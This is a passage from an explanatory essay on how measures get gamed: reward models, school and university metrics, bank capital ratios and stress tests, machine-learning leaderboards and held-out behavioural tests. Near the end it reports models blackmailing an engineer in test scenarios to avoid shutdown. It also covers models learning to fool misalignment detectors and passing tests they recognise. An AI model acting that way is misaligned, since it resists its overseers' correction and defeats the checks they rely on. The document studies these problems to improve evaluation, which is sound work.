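A model in training could learn to write answers that seem familiar enough to avoid the penalty but still exploit the reward model. Selection alone can cause a similar problem. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) shows that when a learned safety filter wrongly accepts some unsafe answers, picking the highest-scoring accepted answer can make those mistakes more common in the output. Xu and colleagues and Miao and colleagues did test their methods in reinforcement learning, but they mostly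 used language models as judges, which may share the reward model's biases.

Choosing the penalty weight is a problem for most of these methods. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues got their best results when the penalty had 60% to 80% of the total weight, but on BigBench-Hard a weight of 100% was far better than a mixture. A weight tuned on one task could therefore work badly on another, and choosing a better one requires knowing how unreliable the reward model is. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned weight may partly compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty estimates. If so, replacing it with a value derived from theory would require better estimates. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) avoids much of this tuning by selecting answers through pairwise preferences. Its win rates depended little on the strength of its regularization.

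The language models in the table's experiments had at most 8 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues left tests of models with around 70 billion to future work. Larger models may find exploits that look less unusual.

Biases that annotators share are a problem at any size, because they don't make an answer look unfamiliar. Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning would also preserve the scores that these biases inflate, because the human comparisons support those scores.

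Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, try to catch such errors by having a language model describe them. Periodically during training, the language model reads recent outputs and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage, and a judge applies these penalties to every new output. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks. With the penalties, training could run longer and gave better results, even after the researchers had retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. The method can penalize a confident mistake, but only if the language model that writes the penalties identifies it as a mistake.

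## Several measures at once in public institutions

Institutions combine measures in much the same ways as machine learning researchers do. A university ranking is a weighted average of many indicators, and a rule requiring every group of pupils to pass is a minimum across groups. But the people judged by these measures have limited time and money, so putting more effort into one measure usually leaves less for something else.

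### What a bonus takes away

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what this means for pay. One of its examples is the American debate about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect what the tests didn't measure, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

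Suppose tests measure basic skills accurately, but nobody can measure higher-order thinking. Let B₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills and B₂ the value of a little more effort on thinking. Let s be the amount of effort that a teacher takes away from thinking for each extra unit spent on basic skills. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is then

B₁ − sB₂

because each extra unit of effort on basic skills gains B₁ and costs sB₂. If effort on thinking is worth twice as much as effort on basic skills and s is one half, the best bonus is zero, even though the tests are accurate. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, s is negative and the bonus should be higher than B₁. Noise in the tests shrinks the best bonus towards zero, since teachers who dislike risk need compensation for unlucky results.

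In some jobs any bonus does harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a builder who can move effort freely between finishing on time and attention to detail, when the homeowner can measure only whether the work is on time. The builder will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. Even a small bonus for finishing on time would draw all the builder's effort away from detail, so the best contract has no bonus.

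A second measure changes this if it covers the neglected task. An employer who can check quality can safely pay for quantity, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories paying by the piece often monitor quality closely. A second test of basic skills would make the teacher's score less noisy but would give the teacher no added reason to teach thinking skills. If a third task remains unmeasured, people shift effort from it to both of the measured ones. Employers can also keep the same measures but give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another.

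### Rankings and pupil subgroups

A university scored by a weighted average can choose which indicator to improve. It will tend to pick the one that adds most to its total for the money, even if another matters more to students. A single act may also raise several indicators at once, as when pupils cheat on the tests in every subject.

The *U.S. News & World Report* ranking of American universities combines several measures, but many of them rely on figures that the universities supply themselves. In 2022 Columbia University acknowledged that it had submitted inaccurate figures on class sizes and on its teachers' qualifications. Whether or not the errors were deliberate, the two indicators did not fail independently, because both relied on the university's own reporting. A survey of reputation among other universities is harder to distort by misreporting, although last year's ranking may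 influence the answers.

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 used a minimum instead. American schools had to reach a target share of pupils proficient in reading and mathematics, both across the whole school and within each sufficiently large subgroup, such as poor pupils, pupils with disabilities and the main racial and ethnic groups. A school therefore could not make up for one group's failure with another group's success, as it could have under an average.

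The subgroup results protect against neglecting a group, but they are not independent measures of good teaching. All the groups take the same tests, so drilling pupils on test questions can raise every result at once. The target also counts only pupils who reach the threshold, so a school gains nothing under it by helping a pupil who will stay below the threshold or one who is already safely above it.

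Like the minimum of several reward models, the rule lets a single low score decide the outcome. If a school has five subgroups that each have a 90% chance of meeting the target, and their results are independent, it passes only 59% of the time. A school with one such group passes 90% of the time, although it may teach no better. In practice, subgroups overlap and share teachers, so the difference would be smaller.

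### How banks lowered their capital requirements

Bank regulation has used two measures whose weaknesses are nearly opposite. Both concern capital, which is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders and absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue tempt banks to hold too little of it, so regulators set minimum ratios:

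- leverage ratio = capital / total assets
- risk-weighted ratio = capital / risk-weighted assets

The second ratio weights each asset by a percentage meant to reflect its risk. A government bond might have a weight of 0% and a company loan 100%.

American regulators introduced a leverage requirement in 1981. In 1987 the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Paul Volcker, complained that the requirement encouraged some banks to cut back on safe assets, which needed as much capital as risky ones but earned less (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, 2018). The first international agreement, Basel I, therefore adopted five risk weights in 1988. Basel II later allowed large banks to estimate risk with their own models if a supervisor approved.

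A bank could now lower its capital requirement by lending to safer borrowers, which was the purpose, or by underestimating the risk of the borrowers it had. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, could separate the two in Germany because supervisors there approved the new models one loan portfolio at a time from 2007. A company might have loans from two large banks, one that had moved the portfolio containing its loan to the new rules and one that had not yet done so. Both banks estimated the probability that the company would default within a year, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement.

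For the same company in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. For a typical loan, this lowered the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. Yet the banks charged similar or higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the risk. Using actual default rates would have raised the banks' required capital for all loans under the new rules by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

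The underestimates were largest where they saved the most capital. They were also larger for loans issued just after the reform than for loans issued just before it, and banks did not significantly lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the rules for a portfolio changed. Behn and colleagues conclude that the reform changed the banks' incentives, which in turn affected how well the models worked. The rules now influenced the loans whose defaults the models had to predict.

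### Adding the leverage ratio

During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many banks turned out to have very little capital relative to their total assets despite strong risk-weighted ratios. Basel III, agreed in 2010, therefore brought back a leverage ratio alongside the risk-weighted one. A bank has to satisfy both, so its required capital is the larger of the two amounts.

The table shows how this works for a bank with assets of 1,000. The requirements in this example are 8% of risk-weighted assets and 3% of total assets.

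| Bank's assets | Accurate average weight | Reported average weight | Risk-weighted requirement | Leverage requirement | Capital needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 20% | 20% | 16 | 30 | 30 |
| Moderately risky | 37.5% | 37.5% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Risky | 75% | 75% | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Risky, with half the risk reported | 75% | 37.5% | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each requirement limits how far a bank can exploit the other. The safe bank can take more risk without needing more capital until its average risk weight reaches 37.5%. Above that, the risk-weighted requirement is the higher of the two. The leverage requirement limits what a bank can gain by underreporting risk, because the bank needs 30 in capital whatever weights it reports.

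The last row combines the two tricks. The bank holds risky assets and reports half their risk, and it needs no more capital than the safe bank. The ratios also share a numerator, so anything that overstates capital improves both. This was a problem before the crisis, when banks counted instruments other than ordinary shares as capital. According to *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), investors lost confidence in these instruments during the crisis, and Basel III introduced a simpler definition of capital in response, based on common equity.

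### What banks did under both ratios

Choi and colleagues studied the American version of the new leverage rule, which regulators finalized in 2014 and put into effect in 2018. They compared the 15 banks it covered with the 18 next-largest banks. The leverage rule was the tighter constraint for many of the covered banks. At the end of 2013, all 15 were at least two percentage points above their risk-weighted requirement, but six were below the coming leverage requirement.

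The covered banks moved into riskier securities almost as soon as the rule was final. The average yield on their securities rose by 0.43 percentage points relative to the other banks. The covered banks with the least room under the leverage rule increased their holdings of high-yield securities by about 8% relative to the comparison group, so they were buying riskier securities, not just selling safe ones. Choi and colleagues found no similar shift in loans.

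Measures of the banks' overall risk, such as share volatility and the cost of insuring their debt, did not clearly rise. The most constrained banks had also raised more capital, which may have offset the riskier securities. Choi and colleagues call the rule only partly effective because it limited leverage but did not seem to make the banks safer overall.

Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang (2017), in *The leverage ratio, risk-taking and bank stability*, found a more favourable result in the European Union. They compared banks below a 3% leverage ratio with banks above it, before and after regulators announced the new rule at the end of 2009. After the announcement, risk-weighted assets as a share of total assets rose by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more at the banks below 3% than at the others. They then used past cases of bank distress to estimate how much extra capital and extra risk each affect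 the likelihood of distress. In their simulations, banks became less likely to fall into distress even if they took on three times as much additional risk as estimated.

That result is a projection, not an observed fall in failures. It also relies on the risk weights that banks report, which the German evidence gives reason to doubt. The American study's security yields don't have this problem because they come from other sources.

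In *Leverage ratio, risk-based capital requirements, and risk-taking in the United Kingdom*, Fatouh, Giansante and Ongena compared banks subject to the leverage requirement with similar banks that were not, and found no increase in asset risk. The banks subject to the requirement slightly reduced their leverage, and the cost of insuring their debt against default fell relative to that of the other banks. Banks gamed the leverage ratio in some countries but not noticeably in others, and the gaming did not clearly outweigh the benefit of more capital in any of the three studies.

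### The case for one simple rule

Haldane and Madouros, both of the Bank of England, wanted to go further by giving the leverage ratio at least equal status. Their title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving equations. They argue that simple rules can also be better for banks, because a complex model has many parameters to estimate and financial crises are too rare to provide enough data. A large bank's models might have several million parameters, some estimated from less than five years of data.

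They illustrated the point by simulating asset returns from a known formula. With less than about two years of daily data, a simple forecasting model predicted the volatility of the returns better than a model of exactly the right form. The correct model needed some 400 years of data to do better.

They also studied about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. Of these, 37 failed or needed government intervention in the crisis. The failing banks' leverage ratios had been 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors', a statistically significant difference. The two groups' risk-weighted ratios had not differed significantly.

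In *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, De Gregorio (2012) replied that the leverage ratio probably predicted failure so well because regulators did not yet limit it. Banks act to stay above any required ratio, so the ratio stops distinguishing weak banks from strong ones. If regulators had limited leverage instead, he argued, the risk-weighted ratio would have been the better predictor.

One of Haldane and Madouros's own results fits this reply. Among some 8,500 American banks, mostly small, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not, the reverse of their finding for global banks. The American banks had been subject to a leverage limit all along, which Haldane and Madouros mention as a possible explanation. They also suggest that complex rules may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. The comparison can't show which explanation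 is right, because the American banks differed from the global ones in both respects.

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2020) found in *The manipulation of Basel risk-weights* that, for banks under Basel II, the risk-weighted ratio was the better predictor when the risk of a crisis was low, and the leverage ratio was better when it was high. For banks not under Basel II, the two performed about equally well. This pattern suggests that banks adjust their risk weights mainly when they are under pressure to look safe. If complexity or regulation alone made the risk-weighted ratio uninformative, it should have predicted poorly in calm times too.

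Despite their disagreement about the evidence, De Gregorio endorsed treating the two ratios more equally. He warned that limits on both might still not be enough, because risk could move to activities that neither captured. He therefore recommended that supervisors use a broad range of indicators to predict failures and set no limits on some of them, so that banks have less reason to manage those.

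## Hidden tests in machine learning

The held-out test is machine learning's counterpart to the unregulated indicators that De Gregorio recommended. Researchers keep a set of examples out of training and use them only to check the result. A model can memorize its training examples, but it has never encountered the test examples, so its score on them is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on new cases of the same kind.

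Researchers can use one test to evaluate many models if they choose all the models before seeing any scores. With k models and n test items, the largest error in the scores is then roughly √(log k/(2n)), or about 3 percentage points for 1,000 models and 4,000 items.

In practice, researchers look at a model's test score, change the model and test again. Each score reveals a little about the test's answers, so later models can come to fit the particular items in that test. This is called adaptive overfitting.

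### How random guesses can beat a test

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe how someone who knows nothing about a task can climb a competition's leaderboard. Suppose participants submit a list of yes-or-no labels for n items, and the organizer reports what share of them is right. The attacker:

1. submits k lists of random labels
2. keeps the lists that scored above 50%
3. submits a final list that gives each item the label most of the kept lists gave it.

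With 4,000 items, the score of a random list has a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, so the kept lists are right about 50.6% of the time on average. Voting amplifies this small advantage. If the attacker keeps m lists, the number of correct votes on an item exceeds m/2 by about 0.4m/√n on average, while its standard deviation is √m/2. The advantage is therefore 0.8√(m/n) standard deviations. About half the lists survive, so m is k/2, and for k well below n the final list scores about

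1/2 + 0.23√(k/n)

After 1,000 submissions, the attacker's test score is 61%, although their accuracy on new items is still 50%. The best single list of the 1,000 would have scored only about 52.6%.

When submissions build on earlier scores, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test items. To keep the error constant, the organizer would need ten times as many items for ten times as many submissions.

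Kaggle, the largest host of such competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack. Its main protection is a second, private part of the test, which decides the final ranking. Blum and Hardt simulated a competition with 4,000 public and 8,000 private labels. The attacker's final list did well on the public labels but no better than chance on the private ones. The private part protects the final ranking, but the public scores can still be misleading while the competition is running.

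### Revealing less with each answer

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a held-out set that analysts can use many times. They can do whatever they like with the training data but can query the held-out data only through a program. For each model they submit, the program does the following:

1. It computes the model's accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
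2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, it returns the training accuracy. It adds some random noise to the threshold.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out accuracy plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

If a model has not overfitted, analysts get back a number they could have computed themselves, so they learn almost nothing about the held-out data. Added noise limits how much any single held-out example can influence the answers. This idea comes from differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, the number of held-out examples, as long as the number of answers that use up the budget grows more slowly than n².

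Dwork and colleagues tested this on 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. A simulated analyst picked 500 features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and built a classifier from them. Measured on an ordinary held-out set, the classifier's accuracy was over 63%, although its true accuracy was 50%. With the reusable version, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the truth. When 20 of the features were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The method worked in these experiments, but the proof's guarantee does not cover them because they used a lower threshold than it requires.

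Blum and Hardt's own repair, the Ladder, is simpler. The leaderboard publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a margin η, only if it beats the participant's previous best by more than η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. In the attack with random guesses, the attacker would then learn nothing from most submissions.

The proof counts how much a participant can learn. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can change only about 1/η times, or 100 times for a margin of 0.01. A record of when each change happened and what the new score was takes roughly (1/η) × log(k/η) bits. The number of possible records takes the place of the number of models in the formula for models chosen in advance, which gives an error of roughly √(log(k/η)/(ηn)). A wider margin reduces this error but makes the published scores coarser. The best compromise has a total error proportional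 to

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

This grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. No leaderboard can have a worst-case error that shrinks faster than √(log k/n).

For practical use, Blum and Hardt set the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. With this margin, a version of the attack adapted to the Ladder inflated the published score no more than one would expect from picking the best of k random guesses. On 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own system.

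Participants can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed to guarantee a given accuracy then grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Neither repair corrects a bias in the test itself, such as graders' preference for long answers.

### Less overfitting than feared

To measure overfitting in ordinary use, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Among the competitions scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions had 35,247 of them and 249,344 public test items. If one person had used all those submissions for random guesses on yes-or-no labels, combining them by vote would have raised the public score by about 8 points.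 The actual public and private scores were almost identical, even among the top 10% of submissions.

In the three accuracy competitions with the next most submissions, the gap among the top 10% was at most about one percentage point. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had noticeably larger average gaps. One of the five had not divided its items at random, one used recordings from only seven people, and the other three had very small test sets. Roelofs and colleagues still found more small gaps than chance would explain, especially among the best submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. They suggest using at least 10,000 test items to guard against it.

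In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image recognition benchmarks that researchers had used for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran older and newer models on the new sets.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
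| CIFAR-10 | best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Every model did worse on the new tests, but later models' scores dropped less than those of earlier models, and the ranking hardly changed. Overfitting should have made the later models' scores drop the most, because researchers had developed them after many more rounds of testing on the original images. Each additional point on the original test went with about 1.1 more points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) remarks, the best strategy for doing well on the new test was apparently to keep improving on the old one.

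Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images. When they built a test from only the easiest of their candidate images, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test. A small change in how people selected the images thus had a larger effect than years of repeated testing.

One explanation for the mild overfitting, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers in effect follow the Ladder's rule when they use a test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best. Researchers are also looking for real improvements, which Roelofs and colleagues believe are easier to find in these competitions than ways to overfit substantially. The √(k/n) error applies to someone who deliberately extracts the answers.

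### Contamination and selective reporting

Information about a test can leak through contamination as well as through scores. Contamination means that a model's training data contain test items or close copies of them. Language models learn from large parts of the web, so this can happen unintentionally with any published test. The Kaggle results offer little reassurance about contamination, because those participants had no access to the test's answers.

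Users write the questions on Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, but a developer who keeps one month's questions will already have some of the next month's. Users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site computes scores from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that 7.3% of the questions they received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

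To measure how much such data help, the researchers fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of training data. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard and MMLU. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena users, and GPT-4o compared the models' answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
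|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The ArenaHard win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, declined slightly. Some of the gain may be a real improvement at answering the kinds of questions that Arena users ask, which MMLU would not detect. But judging by ArenaHard alone would greatly overstate the model's general improvement.

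Developers can also raise a score without changing any model, by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. This is best-of-n applied to whole models instead of answers. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private models from Meta and 10 from Google on the Arena in the three months leading up to the release of Llama 4. The site did not require developers to publish the results.

To measure the role of luck, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points at 95% confidence, or a standard error of about 11. With this noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points above its true level. Real variants also differ in how well they suit Arena users, so choosing the highest scorer can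 raise the score further. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

A private test does not prevent this kind of selection, because developers need only the scores to do it. Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena publish every result, including those of private variants, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three.

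### Who sees a private test

Some people can still see test questions that are kept off the web. The test's owner has the questions and answers, and a company that pays for a test may ask for a copy. A developer that runs a model on its own servers also receives each question when someone tests the model. After the first test, the questions stay secret only if the developer chooses not to keep or use them. The developer does not receive the answers, but experts or a stronger model can often supply them.

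On Chatbot Arena, this access was unequal. Developers who served their own models received every question users asked those models, while developers whose models ran on other companies' servers could request only 20% of the data involving their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. Private variants also increased a developer's share. When the researchers went from one variant to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

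These findings arose from a dispute between the Arena and Cohere, an AI company that employs many of the researchers. Cohere noticed that users seemed to encounter its new open-weight model less often than proprietary ones. It asked the organizers about this in November 2024 and learned that some developers were testing several private variants. In December the Arena published a policy committing it to consistent sampling.

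The researchers then collected data from January to March 2025 and concluded that the Arena was not following its policy. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. They also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although the Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Cohere has an interest in the outcome because it competes on the leaderboard, and the researchers acknowledge having submitted models themselves. They suggest that some of the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large developers.

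### Held-out checks of behaviour

Developers also use held-out tests to check whether a model behaves well, and the same problem arises when they train on something close to the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues studied this at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Their test placed models in fictional situations where they could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published these scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included the published versions.

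Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests. The researchers generated thousands of situations similar to the tests, collected responses in which the model behaved well, and trained the model on those responses. They also tried a quite different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Additional training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
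|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two datasets produced equally good results on the test but different results in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of behaviour. Training on situations like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations like the test, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

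Kutasov and colleagues say that training on situations like those in the test is risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. The advice data worked partly because Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without that step, the rate was 19%. The researchers also compared many datasets on the same scenarios, so their choice of dataset could be somewhat overfitted to the test. The audits are a check on that too, as long as the researchers don't also use audit results to choose datasets.

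### Detectors for validation or for training

Suppose a developer has a detector that catches many badly behaved models. The developer could penalize a model during training whenever the detector flags it, or keep the detector for a final check and discard any model that fails. The Alignment Forum post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues for the second approach with a numerical example, in which "aligned" means that a model really has the intended goals.

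Suppose 10% of training runs produce an aligned model, and the detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 runs, 90 of the 100 aligned models pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. The developer needs between five and six runs on average to get a model that passes.

Suppose the detector is easy to fool and training penalizes failure. Models that would have been misaligned may learn to pass without becoming aligned. Nearly all models then pass, and the probability that a passing model is aligned is still about 10%. Training can adjust every part of the model to satisfy the detector, while a final check can only accept or reject a finished model.

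The 50% figure assumes that the runs are independent and that all the developer's methods have some chance of working. Readers of the post objected that methods from the same research community may succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that 20% of runs produce an aligned model or that none do. The average is still 10%, but a developer who keeps trying will eventually get a model that passes in either case. The chance that this model is aligned is 69% in the first case and 0% in the second, or 35% overall. Repeated failures are evidence that the methods don't work, so a pass after many failures deserves less trust than a pass on the first attempt.

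A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the general rule. By Bayes' theorem,

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (pass rate of aligned models / pass rate of misaligned models)

Training on the detector usually lowers the ratio on the right, but it may also raise the odds before the test. In the original example, the odds are 1 to 9 and the ratio is 9, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If training on the detector made 60% of models aligned but left the detector unable to distinguish them from the rest, a model that passed would have a higher chance of being aligned, 60%.

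According to the reply, such gains are likely mainly early in training, when a model's values may still be changing and it is not yet capable enough to fake a good result. The reply also notes that discarding models is expensive, and that a developer who can afford only one run gains little from a test that can only reject a model. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise says there is some value in using a detector to guide the development of methods, or even training on it, and that this value is greater when the detector is harder to fool.

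The disagreement is therefore about how much training on a detector improves models compared with how much it makes the detector less reliable. Kutasov and colleagues' results support caution, since training on situations like the test improved the test score but did not change the audit results. But they trained on examples of good behaviour, not directly against a detector, and the effect may differ between detectors.

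A developer with several detectors could train on some and keep the others for validation. As with ensembles, this works only if the detectors make different mistakes. Developers could check this by training against one detector and measuring how much of the remaining misbehaviour the others catch. Even detectors kept only for validation will slowly become less reliable if developers use their results to choose what to try next. Models that recognize tests could also pass them without behaving well elsewhere.

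## Secret rules in banking, schools and lending

A model's developers usually know how a hidden test set will be scored, but not what questions it contains. Some institutions do the reverse and hide the scoring rule. For years, the Federal Reserve told large American banks in advance which hypothetical recession it would test them against, but not the exact formulas it would use to estimate their losses. Hiding a rule makes it harder to game, but also weakens the reward for useful effort, because nobody can be sure which efforts will count.

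### How opacity can balance effort

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham. In 1830 he argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they could not tell which parts the examination would cover.

In their model, an employee has two tasks and the employer wants both done. One task is easier for the employee, but the employer doesn't know which. The employee's cost of effort is

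½ × (effort on the easier task + λ × effort on the harder task)²

where λ is greater than 1. Suppose the employer publishes a fixed rate of pay for each task. The employee will then work only on the task that pays more for its cost, unless the harder task pays exactly λ times as much. The employer can't set that rate without knowing which task is harder. Letting employees choose between two contracts doesn't help, because they can pick the one that pays extra for the task they find easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of published contracts of this kind gets both types of employee to work on both tasks.

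The opaque contract pays β per unit for one task and kβ for the other, where k is less than 1. A coin toss decides which task gets the higher rate, and employees don't know the result when they decide how much effort to put into each. An employee who neglects the harder task earns little if that task gets the higher rate, so a risk-averse employee has a reason to do some of both.

Let g be the gap between the two efforts. Pay then differs between the two outcomes of the toss by β(1 − k)g. For an employee with constant risk aversion r, an extra dollar is worth

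M = exp[rβ(1 − k)g]

times as much in the unlucky outcome as in the lucky one. A unit of effort on the harder task earns kβ in the lucky outcome and β in the unlucky one, so its value is proportional to k + M. For the easier task it is proportional to 1 + kM. The employee works on both tasks only if the ratio of these values equals the ratio of the costs, λ. Solving for g gives

g = log[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)]

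This requires k < 1/λ, since otherwise the two pay rates are too similar to matter. With λ = 1.2, β = 1, k = 0 and r = 1, the employee puts 0.31 units of effort into the easier task and 0.12 into the harder one. With r = 4, the efforts are 0.23 and 0.19. A risk-neutral employee would still do only the easier task.

Opacity makes pay uncertain, which employees dislike, so the employer has to pay them more on average. Ederer and colleagues show that a published contract is better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the employee finds both equally easy, if the employee is not risk-averse enough to work on both, or if the employer cares little about balance. Opacity is better, for example, when the employee only slightly prefers one task, or when the employee is very risk-averse and the employer can measure performance precisely.

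These results cover only contracts with fixed rates of pay. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated published contract could always provide the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost. They prefer the coin toss because it is easier to describe and understand.

The method depends on risk aversion, which also limits where it applies. An algorithm that maximizes average reward is risk-neutral, so it would respond to the coin toss as if both tasks earned the average rate.

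### When fear of failing deters good decisions

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) studies a bank that chooses between a safe and a risky asset. The bank knows how much the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a model's rough estimate. The bank passes the stress test if the estimate is high enough. If it fails, it must replace the risky asset with the safe one and bear a cost.

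If the regulator reveals the estimate, the bank buys every risky asset that will pass, including those it knows to be bad. If the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider its chance of failing. With a gain of u from passing and a cost of c from failing, it buys the asset only if its chance of passing is at least

c/(u + c)

Bad assets are less likely to pass, so the bank now has a reason to avoid assets it privately knows are bad. But it may also avoid good assets that the regulator's model could misjudge.

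Suppose u = 1 and c = 3, so the bank needs a 75% chance of passing. There are three equally common kinds of risky asset, and the safe asset is worth 0 to society.

| Asset | Value to society | Chance of passing a hard test | Chance of passing an easy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Fair | 1.5 | 60% | 80% |
| Weak | −2 | 30% | 50% |

If the regulator reveals the estimates, the average value to society is 0.70 with either test. With a secret hard test, the bank buys only strong assets and the average falls to 0.60. With a secret easy test, it buys both strong and fair assets, and the average rises to 1.03.

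Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. Secrecy discourages gaming, and an easier test removes the excessive caution it can cause. But the result can reverse if one pass mark has to suit very different banks, because banks that worry little about failing will still buy weak assets and banks that worry a lot will avoid even strong ones.

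Partial disclosure is sometimes better than full disclosure or full secrecy. If a bank loses little by failing the test, the regulator would need a very hard test to restrain it, and such a test would also reject many good assets. The regulator can instead make an announcement only when an asset's estimate is far above the pass mark. Without an announcement, the bank infers that its chance of passing is lower and becomes more careful. However, the bank will buy any asset that gets an announcement, even one it knows is bad.

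### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

The Federal Reserve began testing large banks after the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Each year it projects how their capital would change over nine quarters of a severe recession. Since 2020, the results have directly affected capital requirements. A bank's stress capital buffer is the projected fall in its main risk-weighted capital ratio, from its starting value to its lowest point, plus a year of planned dividends. If the ratio would fall from 12% to 9% and the dividends equal 0.5% of risk-weighted assets, the buffer is 3.5%.

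According to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025), the stress test uses 21 component models. Before 2019, an appendix to the annual results described them in general terms. From 2019 the Fed also published some information about their structure, a list of the most important variables, and examples of how they treated hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks still could not calculate their own results exactly.

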